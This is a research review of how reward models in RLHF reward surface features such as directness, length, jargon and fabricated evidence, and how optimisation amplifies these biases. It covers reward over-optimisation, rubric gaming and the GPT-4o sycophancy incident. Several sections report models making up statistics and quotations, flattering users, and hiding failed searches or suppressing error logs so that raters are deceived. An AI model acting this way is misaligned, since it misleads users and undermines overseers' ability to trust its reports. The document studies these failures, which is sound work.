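The preference for vagueness matters especially for unsupported answers, because broad claims are hard to prove wrong. The researchers tested it on questions about language technology research, where vagueness is clearly a flaw. In the fishing-net example, the drivers in answer B (regulation, consumer demand, cheaper materials) are vague in this sense because they would fit almost any green product.

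Reward models can also reward false evidence. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes an independent audit of a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The auditors rewrote answers without changing their length and compared the reward model's scores with a stronger language model's verdicts. Ten of the 17 features they tried raised the reward model's scores even though the stronger model counted them against the answer. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details, and a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official. The stronger model's verdicts can be wrong, but a fabricated quotation is clearly a fault.

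### What happens to a hedge

People tend to rate assertive answers higher, and reward models have learned a similar preference. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test for reward models and added a line stating the writer's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. They made two versions of each answer, one with a random number from 0 to 3 and one with a number from 7 to 10. Every reward model they tested favoured the high-confidence version to some degree, whether the underlying answer was good or bad, though the effect was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score.

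A number at the end of an answer is an unusual way to express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested ordinary wording, and began by setting out how a sound reward model should rank four kinds of answer:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct but hedged) ≥ r(wrong but hedged) ≥ r(wrong and direct).

This ranking rewards a policy for hedging when it is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose the four answers score 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and the policy has a probability p of being right. A direct answer scores 3p on average, and a hedged one scores 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, so hedging scores higher when p is below one half. If the reward model favours directness for wrong answers as well as correct ones, a direct answer scores higher on average at every value of p.

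Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three were Skywork models, including the one that led the main public ranking at the time. The other two were a model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and an older model built on DeBERTa. The questions covered school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. Each answer appeared in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

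When an answer was wrong, the reward models usually scored its direct form above its hedged form. The only exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set was the AllenAI model on general knowledge, which scored the hedged form higher 63% of the time. Hedging a correct answer made it 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to outscore a direct wrong one. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked Skywork model scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged correct one almost three times out of four.

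| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong answer (academic questions) | The same, after correction | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (all questions) | The same, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 38% | 49% | 9.4 points | −3.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 3% | 83% | 30.6 points | −1.5 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 6% | 70% | 23.1 points | 1.8 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 28% | 80% | 22.6 points | 0.5 |
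| Skywork, Llama 8B | 2% | 47% | 27.1 points | 0.8 |

Some penalty for the hedge is reasonable, because "I'm not entirely sure" adds little to a correct answer about arithmetic and doesn't tell the reader which part is in doubt. It's hard to defend scoring a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one was hedged. The experiment used only this one stock phrase, on questions with known answers. The penalty barely depended on whether the reward model could solve the question. The top-ranked model preferred the direct form of the correct answer over the hedged form 99.7% of the time on academic questions it judged correctly, and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong.

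### Longer answers no longer always win

Researchers have studied length longer than any other surface feature. According to the review by Lamparth and colleagues, choosing the longer answer matches about 57% of people's votes in two large public collections, which corresponds to a bonus of about 0.3 points. Some of this bonus is deserved, since a longer answer can contain more useful information. When researchers tried to remove the preference for length entirely, their reward models made more than twice as many errors on prompts where people had preferred the longer answer.

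Fein and colleagues found that an older DeBERTa reward model favoured long answers but newer models did not, although this work is usually summarised as showing that reward models favour length. They took school mathematics problems and paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171 words. They then had a language model expand the correct answer to about 477 words without changing the result. A sound reward model should pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often with either version.

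DeBERTa picked the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was short, no better than chance, and 83.7% of the time when it was long. All four newer models did worse when the correct answer was long. The AllenAI model fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, and the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B fell from 84.9% to 71.0%. Their developers had selected the training data to discourage padding, and seem to have overcorrected for length.

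The direction of the length bias also depends on the task. When Lamparth and colleagues compared many answers to the same everyday request, four of these five reward models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers, with correlations between 0.07 and 0.17. So a claim about length bias now needs to specify both the reward model and the kind of question.

### Taking a direction out of the model

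Fein and colleagues found they could correct the hedging penalty without retraining the reward model. A reward model represents the question and answer as a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score from h in its last step. The researchers recorded h for hedged and direct versions of several hundred answers, averaged each group, and subtracted the direct average from the hedged one. They then scaled the difference to length 1, which gave a direction p that points from direct answers towards hedged ones.

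For a new answer, the correction measures how far h extends along p and subtracts that part:

h(new) = h − α(p · h)p,

where α sets the strength of the correction and is normally 1. The last step then computes the score from h(new). If that step is a weighted sum with weights w, the score changes by −α(p · h)(w · p). In other words, the correction cancels the points that the model was adding or subtracting for how hedged an answer looked.

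This correction reduced the accuracy penalty for hedging to almost nothing, as the table shows. It also made the reward models' preference for direct answers depend more on whether they judged the question correctly. After the correction, the top-ranked Skywork model preferred the direct form of the correct answer on 65% of the academic questions it judged correctly, but on only 34% of those it got wrong. This suggests the model already had some information about its own uncertainty, which the blanket penalty had hidden. Average accuracy on a broad test of reward models stayed at 70.1%.

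A similar correction for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers from 56.2% to 75.5%. It lowered the accuracy of the older DeBERTa model from 83.7% to 46.6%, so DeBERTa's apparent skill on these problems had come from length alone.

Full correction, which removes the whole direction, can discard useful information from a reward model that already responds sensibly to confidence. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether the highest-scoring label tracked the reward model's own accuracy. Full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the Skywork model based on Qwen 8B, but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the top-ranked Skywork model. Half-strength correction left the top-ranked model's correlation unchanged.

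This method did not work well for agreement with the user. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement also made them less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right, apparently because the models represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

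Retraining on counterexamples is another option. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs of answers in which neither had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting that answer. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points on lists and on agreement with the user.

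Leng and colleagues added random confidence scores to existing answer pairs and trained the reward model to favour high confidence on the chosen answer and low confidence on the rejected one. Llama 3 8B trained with this reward model had a calibration error (the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) of 0.12 on common-sense questions, compared with 0.17 after ordinary RLHF. Because the method needs no answer key, it can be used for questions like the fishing-net one, but it also ties confidence to what raters liked, which may have been an unsupported answer.

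### When correcting one bias feeds another

These corrections all target a feature that someone has already identified. Lamparth and colleagues argue that training may then push the policy towards a different feature, a failure they call reward bias substitution. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model, for 600 steps with the top-ranked Skywork reward model. They subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer, and did four runs each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

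At the largest penalty, λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that equals the reward gap between two answers when 94% of raters prefer the higher-scoring one.

| | Starting model | No penalty (λ = 0) | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
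| Correct on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Calibration error on trivia | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, and performance on multiple-choice questions held steady. On open trivia questions, however, the model became less accurate and more confident, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. A developer who checked only answer length and multiple-choice performance would have missed these problems.

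Lamparth and colleagues attribute the shift to penalties on hedging. Models tend to write more when they are uncertain because they add qualifications. A length penalty discourages these qualifications, and the reward model already gives hedged answers lower scores, so both push the policy towards stating claims without qualification.

The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment supports it only in part. The evidence that the penalty did harm is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. Stated confidence rose by 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points, so overconfidence grew mostly because the model was wrong more often. The penalty might have taught the model to leave out words that helped it find the answer. The researchers did not test directly whether the policy had come to rely more on confidence to earn reward, and they used one policy, one reward model and one set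 of training prompts. The accuracy estimate at λ = 8 is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

In the runs without a penalty, confidence, accuracy and calibration error all stayed close to their starting levels, even though the reward model strongly penalises hedges. This counts against the claim that preference-based training always makes a model overconfident. It doesn't show that such training is harmless, because Meta had already used it on the starting model, and any rise in confidence may have happened then. The runs were also short, at 600 steps.

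Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference-based training and found that the trained versions gave themselves high confidence scores much more often, but this did not always worsen their calibration. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Ordinary RLHF lowered the calibration error in nine of these twelve comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine.

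Overconfidence can also arise without preference data. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports it in a small model whose training rewarded only correct answers.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot reveal the shift

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a benchmark, by looking at how it scores a fixed set of answers that people or other models wrote earlier. But training is meant to change which answers the policy writes, and the benchmark doesn't contain the new ones.

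If a developer trains three chat models with the same length penalty, each might shorten its answers differently. The first might leave out padding, the second hedges and the third facts. The penalty would then improve the first model, make the second overconfident and make the third less informative. The benchmark result would be the same in all three cases, because the reward model, the penalty and the benchmark are the same.

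Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their simplest case, the reward is the sum of three features of an answer, which we can call length, confidence and quality. If a developer removes length from the reward, the policy's average confidence after training changes by

−cov(length, confidence) / β,

and its average quality changes by −cov(length, quality) / β. Here cov is the covariance among the starting model's own answers, which is positive if two features rise together and negative if one falls as the other rises. β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the starting model's longer answers are usually its less confident ones, the first covariance is negative, and removing length from the reward raises confidence. A benchmark of other people's answers doesn't contain these covariances. Adding more questions or measuring more features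 wouldn't help, and neither would knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer.

A benchmark made up of the starting model's own answers is a partial exception. With it, a developer can in principle estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the answers that training will favour. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to answers that the starting model would rarely have written.

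The researchers also found the problem in a published length correction, which estimates the typical reward at each length and subtracts it. They generated 64 answers to each question and had five reward models pick the best. The correction cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all everyday requests were pooled, but the strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same request, which are the ones a reward model has to choose between. On mathematics, the accuracy of the AllenAI model's picks fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

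The correction from Fein and colleagues did better. In all five models, it weakened the link between length and reward among answers to the same request. Four of the models also picked better answers to everyday requests, but the AllenAI model picked worse ones. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so a test by another group would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy, or at least to select among its answers, and then measuring length, confidence and agreement with the user alongside correctness. They also advise repeating this with at least two starting models. The check still covers only the features that someone thought to measure, and it needs questions with known answers.

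## What happens when a model is optimised for the ratings

Suppose a chat model, before any training on ratings, answers the fishing-net question like answer A 60% of the time and like answer B 40% of the time. The reward model gives 1 point to A, which states that no reliable estimate exists, and 2 to B, which gives an unsourced figure of $412 million. The trade-off between a higher score and the penalty for distance from the starting model has an exact solution, so we can calculate how often the trained model would give each answer.

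### From scores to shares

The solution is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

The question is x and an answer to it is y. π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model answers x with y, and π(y|x) is the same probability for the trained model. r(x, y) is the reward, β is the weight of the penalty, exp(z) means e raised to the power z, and ∝ means "in proportion to". To make the probabilities add up to 1, we divide each right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers, usually written Z(x).

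*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this by rewriting the training objective as a constant minus β times the KL distance between the policy and the distribution above. That distance is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the objective is highest when the policy matches that distribution.

With β = 0.5, answer A gets a weight of 0.6 × e² = 4.43 and answer B gets 0.4 × e⁴ = 21.84. The sum is 26.27, so B's share rises from 40% to 21.84 / 26.27, or 83%. If the judge instead checks sources, finds no evidence for the $412 million figure and gives B 0 points, B's weight is 0.4 × e⁰ = 0.4 and its share drops to 8%.

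| Weight of the penalty | B's share if B scores 2 | B's share if B scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% |
| β = 1 | 64% | 20% |
| β = 0.5 | 83% | 8% |
| β = 0.2 | 99% | 0.4% |

Both columns use the same optimiser. With stronger optimisation (a smaller β), the model gives the unsupported answer almost always or almost never, depending on what the judge could check.

The formula can also turn a modest preference into a near-certainty. The one-point gap between the answers means that about 73% of raters prefer B. If the starting model wrote the two answers equally often and β were 1, the trained model would reproduce that split. At β = 0.2, it writes A only about 1% of the time, even though about 27% of raters prefer it. Small biases grow in the same way. At β = 0.1, the 0.18-point bonus for jargon multiplies the odds of a jargon-filled answer by about six.

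Training can also make a rare answer common. For example, a third answer, C, might attribute the $412 million to an invented trade report. If the starting model writes C once in a thousand times and the reward model gives it 4 points, its share after training is about 10% at β = 0.5 and about 98% at β = 0.2. A reviewer who sampled a few hundred answers from the starting model might never have seen it.

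Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for how optimisation changes the frequency of any trait. The change equals the covariance, among the starting model's own answers, between having the trait and the weight exp(r/β), divided by Z. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the trait's starting frequency, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without it. In the fishing-net example, with β = 0.5, the change in B's share is 0.4 × 0.6 × (54.6 − 7.4) / 26.27 = 0.43, which takes B from 40% to 83% as before. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a model that reliably corrects a certain mistake is hard to push off course unless the reward gap is very large.

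The researchers studied sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user pushed a mistaken claim, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, the share of agreeing answers rose where the reward favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction.

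This is good evidence that the direction of the reward matters more than optimisation itself. However, Shapira and colleagues derive their exact formulas for an ideal case, with unlimited comparison data and a policy that can take any form. A real policy is a neural network trained for a limited number of steps, and each step changes its answers to many questions at once.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

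In reward over-optimisation, training keeps raising the measured score after true quality has begun to fall. Gao and colleagues measured this pattern for learned reward models in 2022. For the method of writing n answers and keeping the best-scoring one, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives their result as

true quality = d₀ + d₁√k − d₂k,

where k grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, and the d's are constants that depend on the reward model's size. The square-root term dominates at first and the negative term later, so quality peaks at √k = d₁ / (2d₂). With the invented values d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 0.25, quality has risen by 4 points at k = 16, and the whole gain is gone by k = 64. Direct preference optimisation shows the same pattern, sometimes before training has gone through the data once.

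Developers can collect new ratings of the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before they score do better than ordinary ones on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

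When the reward is faulty, true quality can rise and then fall, but it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct. Harm comes from errors that correlate with something the policy can do more of.

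Recent training runs show the harmful case clearly. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is now a common way to train on open-ended questions, including medical advice and explanations of research. The researchers used GPT-4o mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers from the model being trained to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much, which is why developers rarely use one to score every answer in training.

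On medical questions, the two judges' scores for an 8-billion-parameter model rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then declined from a peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak, to roughly 46% at step 600. A developer who tracked only the training reward would have missed both declines.

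Many of the criteria were generic, such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a bulleted summary. So a rubric can bring surface features back into the reward even though it is meant to make quality explicit. Removing a random part of the rubric at each step reduced the fall on science questions to between 16 and 18 points.

The stronger judge is also a model and can be wrong. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias would shift its scores by a constant amount, so it couldn't make them fall while the training judge's scores rose. They acknowledge that a bias that grows as the policy's style changes could do this. They also examined which criteria the training judge wrongly marked as met and how the answers changed. Both suggested template-like shortcuts, which makes over-optimisation the likelier explanation.

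In an extreme version of the problem, the reward has no term for correctness. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded answers only for their length and the number of citations and legal terms they contained. Average length rose from 107 to 193 words, and legal terms became more than ten times as frequent. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%.

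This happened mostly because answers were cut off before the verdict, not because the model forgot how to reason. The model had to put its verdict on the last line, and training and testing both cut answers off after 256 tokens. The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so answers filled the space and usually left no room for the verdict. Only 11% of answers still contained one. Those were right 66% of the time, compared with 56% before training, though this rests on about 35 answers. In a separate set of the trained model's answers, every case name the researchers extracted passed an automatic check for plausible format, but that check can't tell whether a case exists.

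### Raters who see only part of what happened

In these examples, a better judge could in principle have caught the fault by reading the answer more carefully. But sometimes the relevant facts aren't in the answer. A chat model may search the web, open ten pages and find nothing useful, while the rater sees only the final text. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF teaches a policy in this situation.

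They call the true value of everything that happened G. The rater observes part of it, forms a belief about the rest, and judges by the value that this belief leads them to expect, G_obs. Averaging over everything a policy π does gives its true value, J(π), and its apparent value, J_obs(π). Standard RLHF treats ratings as if raters had seen everything, so with unlimited data it finds the policy with the highest J_obs. (This result assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.)

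The rater can be wrong in either direction. The overestimation error is E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G), and the underestimation error is E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs). With Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ for their averages under a policy, Lang and colleagues define two failures of a policy π relative to a comparison policy π′:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π′) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π′). The rater overestimates the policy by more, and the policy looks better.
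- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π′) and J(π) < J(π′). The rater underestimates the policy by less, but the policy is really worse.

Suppose a model searches for estimates of the fishing-net market, and half of its searches succeed. A sourced figure is worth 5, an admission that the search failed is worth 0, and a made-up figure is worth −2. The rater can't see the search. When an answer gives a figure, the rater believes there is an 80% chance that it came from a successful search, so the answer's expected value to the rater is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6. The model can also attach a full search log to a real figure, which removes all doubt but wastes the reader's time and lowers the answer's value from 5 to 4.

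| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits failed searches | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hides failed searches behind a made-up figure | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Admits failures, attaches logs to real figures | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hides failures, attaches logs to real figures | 1.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 0 |

The policy in the first row has the highest true value. Compared with it, hiding failures is deceptive inflation and attaching logs to real figures is overjustification. The last policy does both and has the lowest true value but the highest apparent value, so training on these ratings would select it.

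Lang and colleagues prove that this result holds more generally. If the truly best policy doesn't get the best ratings, and the best-rated policy isn't truly the best, then the best-rated policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows because J_obs − J always equals overestimation minus underestimation (Ē⁺ − Ē⁻). Moving from the truly best policy to the best-rated one raises J_obs and lowers J, so the difference grows, which requires overestimation to rise or underestimation to fall. They argue that the same holds for direct preference optimisation.

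Their own examples involve an assistant that installs software while a rater reads the log. In one, the assistant adds a command that suppresses error messages, so a failed installation doesn't show in the log. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of a silent log, training favours suppressing errors. In the other, a successful installation is silent by default, and a rater who is too suspicious of silence pushes the assistant to print long logs that nobody wants to read. In the search example, hiding failures stops improving ratings once the rater gives a bare figure less than a 2-in-7 chance of being real, but at that level of distrust the logs improve ratings even more. Making the rater more suspicious therefore only replaces hidden failures with unnecessary logs.

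"Deceptive" here describes the effect on the rater's beliefs, whether or not the model intends it. The theory assumes that raters judge sensibly given what they believe, which is generous, but it also assumes that their beliefs stay fixed however the policy behaves. A real rater who discovered that the model never admits a failed search would start to doubt its figures. If raters knew exactly how the policy behaved and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J and the problem would vanish, but Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

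A developer may be able to correct for some of what raters can't see. In small simulations, a training method given the rater's exact beliefs found the truly best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF had missed it. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to every rater with or without the command that hides errors, so no number of ratings could distinguish the two.

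### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the same concern on people. The paper appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and other researchers often cite it as proof that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead.

The first task was reading comprehension. The model received a question about a story of about 5,000 tokens, with one correct and one tempting wrong answer, and had to choose one and argue for it. The second task was to write programs for difficult coding problems, each with about 34 tests to establish whether the program was correct. The researchers first trained small models (Llama 2 7B for reading, DeepSeek-Coder 7B for programming) on good examples, then applied reinforcement learning with three different rewards:

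- For reading, a task-specific reward model that had learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own questions.
- For programming, a reward for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests.

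Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the reading answers. They could consult the story but had only three minutes, which isn't enough to read it all. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes each and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task.

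| Reward used in training | Rise in human approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers judged correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely improved. In the general reading setting, correctness fell from about 52% to about 50%, close to the result of guessing between two options. The last column shows a false positive rate for only the questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain the increase in that rate.

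Carelessness doesn't explain the extra errors either. On the reading task, judges used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of judges, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained model, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

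RLHF also changed the answers. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and an argument might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent and the made-up evidence was more convincing. One answer about academic publishing supported the wrong option with invented economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the "statement and statistics" showed that option was correct. Wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, but they often passed every test the judges wrote. One passed all of its judge's tests but only 27% of the full set.

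As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models directly on correctness, using the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. Correctness rose, and the models misled judges far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to lie in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

### A dispute about what the judge could see

Fluri, Chandna and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the reading experiment. They had meant to build on the work, but became suspicious when each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

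Fluri and colleagues found that the reward model was never given the story. It received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it could not check whether the argument was true. The policy received only the opening of each story, because the code cut the text to a few hundred tokens. When they used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the question, it classified about 86–88% of them as insufficient. The published paper doesn't mention that the reward model lacked the story or that the policy's copy was cut short.

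If right and wrong answers come with equally persuasive arguments, a judge without access to the story gives them the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) in the optimum formula then scales the probabilities of both equally, so training should make the answers more persuasive without changing the proportion that are right, however long it lasts.

Fluri and colleagues reran the general reading setting with the full story available to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer texts, rewrote the reward model's prompt, and had the policy reason before choosing an answer. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose.

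They then repeated the experiment with stories missing or shortened, as in the original, but kept the newer model and the new prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which is the pattern they had counted as reward hacking. They attribute the reward hacking in the original to the missing text, but it disappeared in this rerun while the text was still missing, so the newer model or the prompts must have been enough to remove it. The comparison does establish that access to the story made the difference between learning almost nothing and learning to answer correctly.

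Fluri and colleagues also did not repeat the human study, so their rerun does not test the paper's central measurement. Their improved model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether people find those wrong answers more convincing than before. They did not rerun the task-specific reading setting or the programming one either. However, they found that the code truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the solutions to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

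Wen's group replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that a person with only a few minutes can't check every claim against a long article, and that a reward model without the article imitates that person. They added that widely used training software commonly cuts long texts short, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so. Fluri and colleagues answered that developers would treat both limits as serious bugs, because anyone who wants a model to answer questions about a story will give it the story.

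Each side is right about a different kind of question. The experiment is an unrealistic picture of how a competent developer trains a model to read, and people shouldn't cite it as showing that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading by default. But when the question is the size of the compostable net market in 2030, there is no full text for a developer to restore. Neither the policy nor the judge has the answer, and the judge must still choose. The original experiment resembles that situation quite closely, although it was presented as more general.

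Access to evidence also differed among the human judges, the reward model and the policy in Wen's study. The judges had the story but not the time to read it. The reward model had neither the story nor any tool for checking quotations from it. The policy lacked most of the story, so it often couldn't have been right even if the judge had rewarded accuracy perfectly. Fluri and colleagues restored the story to both the policy and the reward model, never to only one. A useful next experiment would give the story to the judge alone, because a policy without the evidence could still learn to answer "I don't know" if the judge could check its answers.

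### Ratings from users and ratings from paid annotators

Fluri and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial products. But they distinguish between paid annotators, who compare answers under a developer's instructions, and users, who react to answers in their own conversations. The best-documented commercial case involves feedback from users.

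On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) gives the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a longer account. The company trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believed that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes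 rate agreeable answers more highly.

A small change in the weights alone can have a large effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal scores correction 1 point above agreement, while the user signal scores agreement 2 points above correction. If the user signal has 20% of the weight, correction leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. At β = 0.2, a policy that initially agreed half the time ends up agreeing 12% of the time. If the user signal has 50% of the weight, agreement leads by 0.5 points and the same policy ends up agreeing 92% of the time.

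OpenAI's account doesn't support the conclusion that paid annotators' ratings had kept the model's answers honest and users' ratings made them less so. OpenAI does not say who or what supplies the primary signal, and it never mentions paid annotators. It also describes thumbs-down ratings as often useful, since they usually mean that something went wrong.

There are still reasons to expect users' feedback to differ from paid annotators'. Users rate answers to their own questions, so a user with a mistaken belief also judges whether the model should have corrected it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this produces more sycophantic reward models than having someone else rate the answers, because an independent rater is less likely to share the user's mistake. Paid annotators can also favour agreement if they share a common misconception or find a supportive answer kinder.

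The distinction also bears on the dispute over Wen's experiment. The general reward model in that experiment had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, which come from people judging answers to their own prompts. In that respect, its training data was closer to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than to paid annotators' comparisons, whatever other flaws the set-up had.

OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the new reward signal. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model, judging by their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

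## What pretraining and right-or-wrong tests contribute

GPT-3 already produced plausible falsehoods in 2020, so preference-based training can't be the whole explanation for answers like the $412 million figure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offered two other explanations: learning to predict text leads to errors even if the text contains none, and tests that mark answers only right or wrong reward guessing. A revised version appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

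Both papers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood that a model states confidently. In the 2025 paper, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn, but all three answers seem plausible to anyone who doesn't know it.

### Why clean text still leads to errors

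The argument connects writing answers to the simpler task of sorting them into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it gives each possible answer a probability. We count an answer as "valid" if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible wrong answers. We then test this sorter on a mixture of half valid answers and half wrong answers picked at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

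writing error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid answers, and δ is the gap between the model's total probability for the answers above the cut-off and their total probability in the training text. This gap measures a weak form of miscalibration.

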